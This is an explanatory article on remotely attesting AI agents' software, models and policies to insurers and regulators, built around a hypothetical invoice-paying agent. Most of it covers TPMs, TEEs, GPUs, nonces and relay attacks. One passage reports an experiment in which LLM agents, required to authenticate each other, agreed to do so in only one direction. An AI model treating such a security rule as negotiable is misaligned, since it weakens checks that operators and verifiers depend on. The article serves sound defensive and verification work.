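# Remote attestation of AI agents to regulators, insurers and other outside verifiers

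## What remote attestation is and who takes part

In remote attestation, a computer sends an outside party a signed statement about the software it is running. The signing key is stored in the computer's hardware, where the owner is not meant to be able to copy or misuse it, so the outside party can check the statement without taking the owner's word. Engineers first built it for personal computers. Researchers now propose it for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out by calling other software.

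The company that runs an agent, its operator, tells an insurer or a regulator that the agent uses an approved model and works under approved rules. The insurer cannot inspect the machine the agent runs on, and even if it sent someone to look, the operator could change the software an hour later.

In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent that pays supplier invoices. Any payment above 10,000 euros needs a person's approval, and the company's insurance policy requires that approval check to be active. A payment of 48,000 euros goes out and is disputed. The company says the check was on. The insurer wants to know whether it was, whether this payment went through it, and whether anybody approved the payment. The approval rule is realistic. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists payments above a predefined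 amount among the critical steps at which an otherwise independent agent stops for human approval.

### Why logs and outside tests fall short

The company can produce a log. Suppose its agent runtime, the software that feeds prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls, records every payment and its approver in a signed entry. These records are useful, and the signatures make later tampering detectable. But Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that every field comes from the same software whose integrity is in question. If someone had disabled the check or swapped the model, the runtime could still produce well-formed, correctly signed entries. Sokolov compares the log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes up, and hardware attestation to the flight recorder, which a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens.

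An insurer might instead test the agent, and there is evidence that testing is worthwhile, at least for checking the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to crafted questions with those of the genuine model. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. These figures don't give a rate for mainstream providers, but they show that the name on a service is little guarantee of the model behind it.

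Subtler swaps are harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed, cheaper version of the same model. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text works better, but several providers did not disclose them in early 2025. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) still rates methods that use output behaviour alone as often weak against realistic substitution. An invoice agent inside a company also usually has no public interface through which an insurer could test it.

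### What an agent consists of

Attesting an agent first requires defining its components. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the outcome. The software that drives this loop and connects the model to its tools is the agent runtime. IMDA divides the agent into more components, including the controls and the logging.

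The invoice agent has six parts: the model, the runtime, the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools (the accounting system and the bank's payment interface), the memory (past invoices and notes on suppliers), and the policy. The policy consists of a file containing the 10,000-euro threshold and a guardrail, a program that checks each payment against that file and blocks it if nobody has approved it.

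Some of these parts are easier to attest than others. The runtime, the system prompt and the policy file stay the same between releases, so a checker can compare them with an approved copy. Memory changes with every invoice, so no approved copy of it exists. Tools often run on other people's machines. The company can show which bank interface its agent will call, but not what the bank's server does with the call. Similarly, if the agent uses a rented model over the network, the company's server can attest the runtime, but only the provider's hardware can attest the model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes an architecture for agents that deal with other organisations. The architecture checks the model, the approved tools and the system prompt against trusted configurations. In the paper's experiments, these checks stopped every model substitution and every system prompt change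 that the researchers tried.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Comparing two short strings is therefore enough to check that a model of several hundred gigabytes is the approved one. In attestation, a measurement is a hash of software or data that the hardware records, or that other software records after the hardware has measured that software. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show whether its contents are appropriate. A policy file has a valid hash whether its threshold is 10,000 euros or 10 million.

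A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message. The check does not show whether the message is true or who holds the private key. To identify the holder, the checker uses a certificate, which is a signed message in which one party states that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The key that signed the certificate may have its own certificate, and so on up a chain, until the checker reaches a key that it has stored and already trusts, called a trust anchor.

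*Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025), a talk by the head of an industry consortium, describes how attestation works. The application runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The chip hashes the TEE's contents and signs the hash with a key whose certificate chain leads back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. An attestation service then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The user wanted a TEE because they did not trust the host, so they cannot rely on the host's word that the application is running in one.

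### The roles in RFC 9334

The common vocabulary comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets it out. It was published in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard. It defines roles and types of message, and leaves data formats and protocols to other specifications.

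| Role | What it contributes | Who holds it in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed claims about its own state | The server that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Attestation result: a signed verdict on the evidence | A checking service, run by the insurer or a third party |
| Relying party | A decision based on the verdict | The insurer |
| Endorser | Endorsements: statements that a signing key belongs to a genuine device with stated properties | The chip maker |
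| Reference value provider | Reference values: the measurements to expect from approved versions | The publishers of the model and runtime; for the policy file, whoever approved it |

The attester contains two kinds of environment. The target environment is the software being examined, here the agent. The attesting environment collects claims about the agent and signs them. If the agent could access the attesting environment, it could forge evidence about itself, so Birkholz and colleagues require enough isolation between the two to prevent that.

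Besides comparing hashes, the verifier applies an appraisal policy, a set of rules written by the verifier's owner. These rules might cover which firmware versions are still acceptable or which of several approved models may run. In the invoice case, this policy is separate from the insurance policy and the agent's own policy file. The relying party has its own rules for using the verifier's result, and it treats the attester as non-compliant until an authentic result arrives and satisfies them. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the attester, from trust, a decision somebody makes about the attester, so an insurer can receive a clean result and still decline the risk.

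RFC 9334 treats a manufacturer as the typical source of reference values, which works for firmware. But the invoice company wrote its own policy file. If it also supplies the reference value, a match proves only that the server is running the file the company says it should be running. For a match to be useful for the insurance contract, someone on the insurer's side has to read the file, agree that it imposes the 10,000-euro rule, and record its hash.

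One organisation may hold several roles, and the architecture sets almost no limits on the combinations. An insurer needs a verifier that the operator does not control, because otherwise it is still relying on the operator's word, even if that word is signed. Sokolov considers the separation between verifier and relying party the important one, but that seems slightly off for an insurer. Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow both roles on the same machine, and an insurer that runs its own verifier loses no independence. A relying party that doubts the verifier can first require it to attest its own software.

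### Passport and background check

RFC 9334 describes two routes by which the verdict can reach the relying party.

In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, which returns an attestation result. The attester keeps this result, like a passport, and shows it to any relying party that asks. The process can fail if the evidence does not satisfy the verifier, the result does not satisfy the relying party, or the verifier is unreachable. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier, as an employer might contact an applicant's university. The verifier returns its result directly to the relying party.

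A passport suits an agent with many counterparties, since the invoice company's bank and its insurer could both accept the same result. But the result can go out of date. The agent's state can change the moment after the attester has produced its evidence, a race that Birkholz and colleagues regard as always possible. A result that the server obtained at nine in the morning is therefore weak support for a payment at four in the afternoon. One way to limit how old a result may be is for the checking party to send a nonce, a fresh random number that has to come back inside the signed message.

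The background-check model suits a regulator's spot check better, because the regulator picks both the moment and the verifier. It is riskier for the operator, because the evidence passes through the relying party and can include details, such as firmware versions, that would help an attacker who obtained them. With either model, the insurer learns about the 48,000-euro payment only if somebody requested and kept an attestation around the time it went out.

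### Origins in trusted computing

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999, and the Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in 2003. Its best-known product is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that records what a computer loads as it starts and signs statements about it. Part of the early interest came from media companies that wanted to send songs only to machines that could prove they were running an unmodified player. This made the technology unpopular. The free software activist Richard Stallman called it "treacherous computing" because it protected the machine against its own owner. Critics asked for an override that would let owners attest to whatever software they liked, but the group's members refused because nobody else could then believe the statement. An insurer needs the protection against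 the owner that Stallman objected to. Isolated processor areas developed over the same period. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* dates ARM's TrustZone to 2004, Intel's SGX to 2015, and cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure Confidential Computing to between 2017 and 2019.

### Other things called attestation

Insurers and regulators already used the word before they met it in this technical sense, and they mostly mean something else by it.

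In accounting, attestation is a professional's report on somebody else's affairs. PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, a standard of the US audit regulator, covers engagements in which a certified public accountant reports on a subject, or on a statement about it, for which another party is responsible. According to Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022), an examination leads to an opinion with reasonable assurance, a review leads to a conclusion with limited assurance, and an agreed-upon procedures engagement leads to findings without an opinion. The terms are easy to confuse because the PCAOB standard calls the accountant the "attester", while in RFC 9334 the attester is the thing being examined and the accountant's nearest counterpart is the verifier. An accountant can judge whether a company's approval procedure makes sense and whether staff follow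 it. Comparing hashes can't show either of these things, but hardware can report which policy file a server loaded. The two methods could be combined by having an auditor read the file and vouch for its hash.

To a cyber insurer, an attestation is often a signed form. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers went to court over one from International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The firm's president had signed both an application for cyber cover and an attestation about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The cover began in April, and the firm suffered a ransomware attack in May. Travelers said it then discovered that the answers were wrong. By late August, both sides had asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, which left the manufacturer with no cover at all, including for the attack (Insurance Journal,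 2022).

The signature on that form gave Travelers a legal remedy, but no way to check before the loss whether the form was accurate. Remote attestation is supposed to provide that check, though it would not have settled everything in this case. The law firm Browne Jacobson recounts the allegation that the manufacturer used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall, not on its servers. A hardware-signed statement that the firewall had it switched on would have been true even if the servers were unprotected. Similarly, the invoice company's server could truthfully attest that the approval check was running while the 48,000 euros left through a payment route that the check did not cover.

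## How security hardware measures software and signs a statement

How much a hardware-signed statement covers depends on which device signs it and what that device can access. Three kinds of device are relevant to agents.

| Device | What it has access to | What it can truthfully sign |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module (HSM) | The keys it stores, its own firmware and settings, and whatever a caller submits | That it holds a certain key and the key cannot leave; also any data from an authorised caller, true or false |
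| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | Hashes that other software sends to it | That it has received a certain series of hashes since the machine started |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | The software loaded into its isolated area | The hash of that software, plus a short field that the software fills in itself |

### Hardware security modules

An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and signs with them on request. Suppose the invoice company uses one for its payment records. The agent runtime writes an entry stating that a named manager approved the 48,000 euros, and submits it. The HSM checks that the caller is allowed to use the key, then returns a signature. It has no access to the agent, the manager or the bank, so it would also sign a false entry.

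Hardware security modules (HSMs) can sign stronger statements about the keys themselves, which is called key attestation. *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for these statements. They cover whether a key can leave the device, whether it ever could, and whether the device generated or imported it. If a key was ever exportable, a copy may still exist elsewhere. The format also covers facts about the device, such as its firmware version and how often it has restarted. It is still a draft, which Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues (2026) revised in July.

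The device's attestation key signs only claims that the device has collected about itself, while separate user keys sign what clients submit. An insurer therefore has to check which key signed a statement. If a user key signed "this key cannot leave the HSM", the signature proves only that a client submitted that sentence.

Verifiers need to read even genuine claims carefully. Many HSMs can report that they are running in a mode that meets FIPS 140-3, the US government's four-level standard for cryptographic devices. A device may run in a mode consistent with Level 3 although the certifying body approved it only for Level 2, so Ounsworth and colleagues tell relying parties to look up the certificate as well. Whoever requests the evidence also chooses which claims go into it. If the operator makes the request and leaves out the claim about whether the key can be exported, the rest will still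 carry a valid signature. The verifier should list the claims it requires in its policy and reject evidence that lacks any of them.

Key attestation already has commercial uses. PKI Consortium's *remote key attestation* gives the example of code-signing certificates, where the issuer wants proof that a software publisher's key is in approved hardware. The issuer's alternatives are to ship the publisher a device or demand a formal audit of how the publisher generated the key.

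The HSM can support a claim about the agent only if it is linked to software that something else has measured. The measuring code can supply the data that the HSM signs, or the company can make the key usable only by attested software. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, describes a version of the second arrangement, in which the relying party can cut off a machine's access to keys when its attestation fails. With such a rule, a signature on the payment record would show that the approved runtime had submitted it. Whether the signature also showed that the manager had approved the payment would depend on how that runtime works.

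### Trusted Platform Modules and measured boot

A TPM has memory that the rest of the computer can't directly change, but it does not inspect that computer. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to send it the measurements, so the attesting environment is the TPM together with that component.

A TPM usually receives measurements through a process called measured boot. When the machine powers on, it first runs a small piece of firmware that is hard or impossible to modify. This firmware hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), sends the hash to the TPM, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for the agent runtime. A tampered bootloader can't prevent its own hash from being recorded, because the hash reaches the TPM before the bootloader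 runs. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so somebody has to vouch for it. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), this is typically the computer's manufacturer.

The TPM keeps the hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only extend the register:

new = H(old || measurement)

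Here H is a cryptographic hash function and || means joining two values end to end. According to tpm2-software (2020), a project that publishes TPM tools, the TPM joins the incoming value to the one in the register, hashes the result, and replaces the old value with the new hash. A single 32-byte register can summarise any number of measurements this way. PCs must have 24 registers, according to a presentation hosted by INCOSE IL, a systems-engineering society.

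A toy register with small numbers makes the behaviour easier to follow. It is only an illustration and would give no security. It starts at 0 and follows this rule:

new = (7 × old + 13 × measurement) mod 101

"Mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. Suppose the bootloader's measurement is 5, the kernel's is 9 and the agent runtime's is 12.

| Measurement | Calculation | Register afterwards |
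|---|---|---|
| Bootloader, 5 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 5 = 65 | 65 |
| Kernel, 9 | 7 × 65 + 13 × 9 = 572 | 67 |
| Runtime, 12 | 7 × 67 + 13 × 12 = 625 | 19 |

The register's final value depends on every measurement and on their order. If someone alters the runtime and its measurement becomes 13, the register ends at 32 instead of 19. If all three measurements are correct but the first two arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 82.

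Real registers need a cryptographic hash because an attacker can easily calculate a measurement that returns the toy register to an earlier value. If the register is at 32, a measurement of 93 brings it back to 19, because 7 × 32 + 13 × 93 = 1433, which leaves 19 when divided by 101. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement. The attacker would have to reset the register by restarting the machine, which also restarts the measuring.

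The registers reflect only what the measuring software passes to them. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can record programs, libraries and kernel modules as they load. The invoice agent's policy file is none of these, so changing the approval threshold will not change the registers unless somebody configures the measuring software to include the file.

To report the registers, the TPM produces a quote. It hashes the values of the selected registers and signs that hash, along with some metadata and any extra data from the caller, such as a nonce. The guide *TPM2_Quote()* explains that the server sends the register values separately from the quote, together with an event log that lists the individual measurements. Neither needs its own signature, because the verifier can check both against the signed hash.

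A TPM can also sign data from outside, so an attacker might write a fake quote and ask the TPM to sign it. Restricted keys prevent this. According to the technical notes *Restrict signatures*, the TPM begins the data it generates with a fixed four-byte marker, and it will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that begins with that marker. User keys in an HSM generally lack this safeguard.

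TPMs can also perform key attestation. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes how one TPM key signs the properties of another, which proves to a certificate issuer that the second key works only inside that TPM. The issuer must first trust the signing key, normally because of a certificate from the TPM's maker.

### Trusted execution environments

A TPM depends on a chain of programs, each of which measures the next. In a TEE, the processor and its own firmware hash the software as they load it into the isolated area, so the measurement can be trusted even if the host's operating system or bootloader is compromised. The signed report includes this launch measurement, the security firmware version, and whether debugging is on, since a debugger could read or change what is in the isolated area.

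Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP each isolate a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. Virtual machines run under a hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that TDX keeps the virtual machine's memory in an encrypted region that the hypervisor cannot read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists Amazon's Nitro Enclaves alongside these two systems, but with Nitro, Amazon's hypervisor itself provides the isolation and signs the attestation report.

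| System | What it isolates | What signs the report | Where the certificate chain ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | A small Intel program in its own isolated area | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's security processor, with a key specific to the chip and its firmware version | AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's larger one | Amazon's hypervisor | Amazon |
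| NVIDIA confidential computing | A graphics processor's memory and its link to the CPU | The graphics processor | NVIDIA |

The insurer has to decide whether to trust the party at the end of each chain. With Nitro, it must trust Amazon to have isolated the agent properly. This may be acceptable, because the insurer wants to avoid relying on the invoice company's word, and that company does not control Amazon's hypervisor. The arrangement would be much weaker if Amazon were running the agent itself. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about chips. Collusion is less likely when the chip vendor and the cloud operator are separate companies, but cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

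Checking the hardware's report can involve another party. The insurer's verifier may follow the certificates from the chip to its maker's root, relying on nobody else. Or a cloud provider may check the report and return a signed token, so the insurer also relies on the provider's checking. Chip makers run similar online services. Spina and colleagues don't rank these routes, but they require the evidence to include which one was used.

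TDX and SEV-SNP reports also have a 64-byte field for the caller's data. The field is too small for a document but can hold a hash, so software in the TEE could hash the verifier's nonce together with the policy file it has loaded and put the result there. The processor signs the field without checking its contents. The insurer can rely on the hash only if the launch measurement matches software that somebody has reviewed and confirmed to hash the policy it enforces. A different program in a genuine TEE could hash the approved policy while enforcing another one.

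The launch measurement covers only what the processor loaded at launch. Spina and colleagues warn that software which passes at that point may later load unauthorised code. TDX has extra registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend while it runs, much like a TPM's, but again only if the software is written to do so. A TEE protects the virtual machine from the host but not from somebody with a password to it, which is a problem when the operator is the party under scrutiny. If the approved software lets the invoice company's administrators log in and edit files, they can change the policy after launch without changing the launch measurement.

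### Graphics processors

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report that covers only the CPU leaves out the hardware that does most of the computation. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode that protects the GPU's memory and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. The mode requires a CPU with its own TEE. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads across many servers, treats that CPU as the trust anchor for the pair.

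*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of this mode, describes how a verifier checks such a GPU. Each GPU leaves the factory with a secret fused into the chip. It combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver software, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been withdrawn. It then reads the attestation report, which contains measurements and identifies the firmware and driver. The verifier uses those identifiers to fetch the matching reference values from another NVIDIA service, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

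A successful check shows that the GPU is genuine, has known firmware and is in confidential mode, but not which model is in its memory. To identify the model, measured software on the CPU side has to hash the model's files before sending them to the GPU.

The CPU and GPU reports must also be linked. Suppose the invoice company has one server with a TEE on its CPU but an ordinary GPU, and another server with a confidential GPU. It could submit the CPU report from the first and the GPU report from the second. Both signatures would be valid, but the model would be running on hardware that the company can read and alter. Spina and colleagues therefore require the verifier to be able to compute the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the CPU's. A GPU report that is old or was made for another session will then fail. In a server with eight GPUs, each GPU has to produce a report, and the whole server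 fails verification if any one of them fails.

A shared nonce does not prove that the two chips are in the same server, since the company could pass the challenge on to the confidential GPU in its other server. To rule that out, the virtual machine on the CPU should itself check the GPU and set up an encrypted channel to it that the host can't read. If the insurer has approved software that refuses to load the model until both steps succeed, the CPU's launch measurement also supports the claim about the GPU.

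*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a September draft written at Microsoft and NVIDIA, proposes a more general link. One component of the server signs a message containing its own measurements, the nonce and a hash of each device's signed evidence. The verifier checks that signature and each device's own. The software that collects the evidence could still leave out a device, so the verifier needs a list of the devices to expect. The draft does not claim to prove where a device is physically plugged in.

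### Checking a quote step by step

Suppose the insurer runs its own verifier and spot-checks the invoice server, which has a TPM. The steps for a TEE report are similar, except that the launch measurement replaces the registers and their log.

1. The verifier generates a random nonce, stores it with the time, and sends it to the server.
2. The server asks its TPM for a quote over the relevant registers, with the nonce as extra data. It returns the quote, the register values, the event log and the certificates.
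3. The verifier checks the signature on the quote and compares the nonce inside it with the one it sent. A mismatch ends the check.
4. It follows the certificates from the signing key up to a trust anchor. A root certificate that arrives with the evidence counts for nothing, because a forger could supply one too.
5. It checks that no issuer has revoked a certificate in the chain, for example after a key leaked. It also compares the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts, and confirms that debugging is off where the hardware reports this.
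6. It recalculates the registers from the event log, and compares a hash of the results with the hash in the quote.
7. It compares each measurement in the log with the reference values, applies its other rules, and signs an attestation result.

The sixth step detects an edited log. In the toy example, a company that starts an altered runtime gets a register value of 32. If it edits the log to show 5, 9 and 12, the verifier calculates 19, which doesn't match the 32 in the TPM's signed quote. If the company leaves the log alone, the totals match, but the seventh step fails because 13 matches no reference value. The reliability of the seventh step depends on the quality of the reference values.

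Checking firmware versions matters because a flaw in old firmware could allow an attacker to make the device report a false state, including a false version number. AMD and NVIDIA reduce this danger by deriving the signing key partly from the firmware, so a chip with outdated firmware can't sign with the key that belongs to the repaired version. This does not help if an attacker with physical access extracts the key.

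A check can also fail for innocent reasons. The company may have installed an update before the insurer received the new reference value, or a component may be faulty. The Trusted Computing Group expects some machines in any large installation to fail, and warns that a single wrong signal could lead to hardware worth millions being condemned. An insurer would be wise to investigate a failure before treating it as a breach of the policy.

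### Keeping old evidence from passing as new

A genuine quote stays genuine even after the system it describes has changed, so it can be replayed. The invoice company could save a quote from a day when the approval check was on, switch the check off, and send the saved quote whenever anyone asked. RFC 9334 describes three ways to prevent replays, and each leaves a different gap.

With a nonce, the verifier knows that the device signed after the nonce was created. Nobody could have predicted the value, so any quote made before the challenge is useless. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes nonces as the common method today. Nonces don't require a clock on the attester's side, but they require an extra exchange of messages, and the verifier must remember each nonce it issues.

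A fresh signature can still cover an old measurement. Suppose the verifier sends a nonce at 16:00:00 and appraises the quote at 16:00:04. The signature is at most four seconds old, but the runtime may have hashed the policy file at 09:00. Birkholz and colleagues suggest adding the time since the nonce was sent to the time the attester reports between measuring and signing. The total would then be seven hours and four seconds, which exceeds a five-minute limit. The sum is only useful if the verifier trusts the attester to report its interval correctly.

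With timestamps, the verifier doesn't need to send a challenge. The attester signs the current time together with its claims, and the verifier rejects anything older than a set limit, allowing for small differences between their clocks. The company can still replay a quote within that limit, such as a two-minute-old quote under a five-minute limit. The method also needs a clock that the operator can't set, and many TEEs have no trustworthy internal clock. If the company controlled the clock, it could set it forward, collect quotes dated next week, and use them next week after changing the software.

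Epoch identifiers suit larger groups. A distributor regularly sends a new identifier to the attesters, verifiers and relying parties, and each attester includes the latest one in its evidence. The receiver accepts only evidence with a current identifier. Nobody has to keep track of individual nonces, and only the distributor needs a clock. An attacker can still replay evidence while its identifier is current. An attacker on the network can also hold back new identifiers from the verifier, which will then accept outdated evidence even if the attester's software has since changed. Signing and numbering the identifiers exposes forged and missing ones, but Birkholz and colleagues concede that this does not stop delays.

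None of the three methods shows what happened between two checks. After one check, the company could restart the server with an altered runtime, let the payment through, and restart it with the approved runtime before the next nonce arrives. Both quotes would match the reference values. But a TPM quote includes a count of restarts, so a verifier that keeps the earlier quote can see that the machine restarted in between and ask why.

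In the passport model, a bank that receives a result some hours old can check it for an expiry time or send its own nonce for the server to sign. An insurer that investigates the 48,000-euro payment a month later will find it harder to tell when a quote kept by the company was signed. Unless the insurer or another outside party recorded when it sent the nonce in that quote, the company could have chosen the nonce itself at any time.

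## Proving which agent is speaking

A valid quote shows that some genuine machine is running the approved software. To connect the quote to the disputed 48,000-euro payment, the insurer must also know that the quote came from the machine that ordered the payment, that this machine was running the invoice agent, and that the agent belongs to the company named in the insurance contract.

### Device, instance, agent and company

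"Identity" can refer to four different things here, and different evidence supports each of them.

| Identity | In the invoice case | What can prove it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | One processor in one server | The chip maker's certificate | Moving to another server |
| Software instance | The copy of the agent that started this morning | A key generated inside the TEE | A restart |
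| Agent | The invoice service, through months of restarts and updates | A credential that gives it a name | A decision by whoever issues the name |
| Legal person | The company that answers for the payment | A company registry or certificate authority | A sale or merger |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats the model's weights and the configured agent as separate identities. It also lists authority delegated by a person or organisation as a separate identity, because no deployed standard lets anyone verify a chain of several delegations. It cites figures showing that 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. If the invoice agent and a refund agent use the same key at the bank, the bank cannot tell from its records which of them ordered a payment.

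### Binding a key to an instance

The processor's attestation key identifies the chip and signs reports for every program that runs in a TEE on it, so each instance needs its own key to be identified. When the approved runtime starts, it generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key into the report's 64-byte field. The insurer checks the report, hashes the public key it received, and compares the two hashes. It then sends a nonce for the instance to sign with the private key, and verifies the signature. If all three checks pass, software with the approved measurement supplied the public key, and whoever answered can use the private key.

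An attestation report does not prove that nobody else can use the agent's key. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the report can't show how the software generated the key or whether a copy exists. A virtual machine restored from a saved state might generate the same "random" key twice. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw that made them return poor random numbers while reporting success. Whoever approves the runtime has to check how it generates the key and that no function exposes the key.

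### Naming the agent

If the key exists only in memory, a restart destroys it. The bank won't want to approve a new key after every restart, so someone has to give the changing instances a stable name.

One way to prove which agent is speaking is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), a standard for naming running software. SPIRE, which implements it, checks properties of the process requesting an identity, then issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the name. The next instance of the same software gets a new certificate or token with the same name.

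SPIRE can include hardware attestation in its checks. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an extension by Pontes and colleagues in which the SPIRE server attests an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine before issuing the document. Services that receive the document rely on that server and do not examine the hardware evidence themselves. If the invoice company runs the server, the insurer still has to take the company's word. The insurer could instead ask for the hardware evidence or require an issuer that the company doesn't control.

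The other common proposal is a verifiable credential, a signed statement by an issuer about a holder. Here the holder is the agent, which has a decentralised identifier (DID) that its owner can create and manage without a central identity provider. An issuer might state that a certain DID belongs to the company's invoice agent and that the agent uses a certain model. The agent presents the credential and signs a nonce to show that it holds the matching key.

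Neither kind of name verifies the state of the software behind it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) notes that an agent can present a valid DID and a correctly issued SPIFFE document while running a compromised model. It also describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents, whose policy required them to authenticate each other, agreed to do so in only one direction. The language models had apparently treated the rule as negotiable. A fixed program outside the model should run these checks.

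### Linking the agent to a company

A chip maker can certify that it made a chip, but that certificate doesn't show who operates the chip today. Sharif (2026) observes in *Agent Identity Framework* that a verifier has no basis for accepting claims signed with a key the agent generated for itself unless a chain leads from that key to an issuing authority. To identify a legal person, that authority has to check a source outside the computer, such as a company register.

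The full chain for the invoice agent would start with a registry or certificate authority confirming the company's public key. The company uses the matching private key to sign the agent's credential, the credential's issuer accepts a particular instance key, and the hardware report links that key to measured software on a genuine chip. An ordinary web certificate may verify only a hostname, so the insurer would still have to link the hostname to its policyholder. It could do this by recording the company's public key in the contract when it writes the policy.

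Sakurai's TEE Anchor links the device directly to an organisation. The organisation signs a certificate over the chip's unique identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the hardware evidence. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though Arm was tested only in emulation, and each operation took under 10 milliseconds. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies the provider, and Intel has a similar scheme for owners of its chips.

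TEE Anchor is meant to show that a machine is in a guarded place where outsiders can't tamper with it. A cloud provider's certificate would give the insurer that assurance. A certificate from the invoice company would make it harder for the company to disown the server later, but it wouldn't protect against the company itself.

### Attested connections and the relay problem

Agents usually reach banks and other services over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. In the opening handshake, the server normally presents a certificate, proves that it holds the matching private key, and agrees on encryption keys with the client. Attested TLS adds hardware evidence. *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evidence sent during the handshake, immediately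 after it, and later in the connection. In the paper's example of the last, an agent must supply fresh evidence before a remote service authorises a high-privilege action. A bank could require this for payments above 10,000 euros.

The evidence has to come from the machine at the other end of the connection. Suppose the invoice company has two servers, one running the approved runtime and the other an altered version that skips the approval check. The insurer connects to the altered server and sends a nonce. The altered server forwards the nonce to the approved one and returns the genuine quote it receives. The quote is fresh, the signature is valid and every measurement matches. This relay attack has been known since at least 2018, when *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, an early design for attested TLS on Intel's SGX, warned that a compromised endpoint could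 claim the properties of a third system.

An instance key stops the simple version of the attack, because the quote contains a hash of the approved server's public key and the altered server can't sign with the matching private key. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the attack works again if that private key leaks. The attacker opens a new connection to the client with session secrets of its own choosing, signs the handshake with the leaked key, and obtains fresh evidence for that key from the genuine server. The client accepts, and the attacker reads everything the client sends. The attacker also forwards each request to the genuine service, so the client gets the answers it expects.

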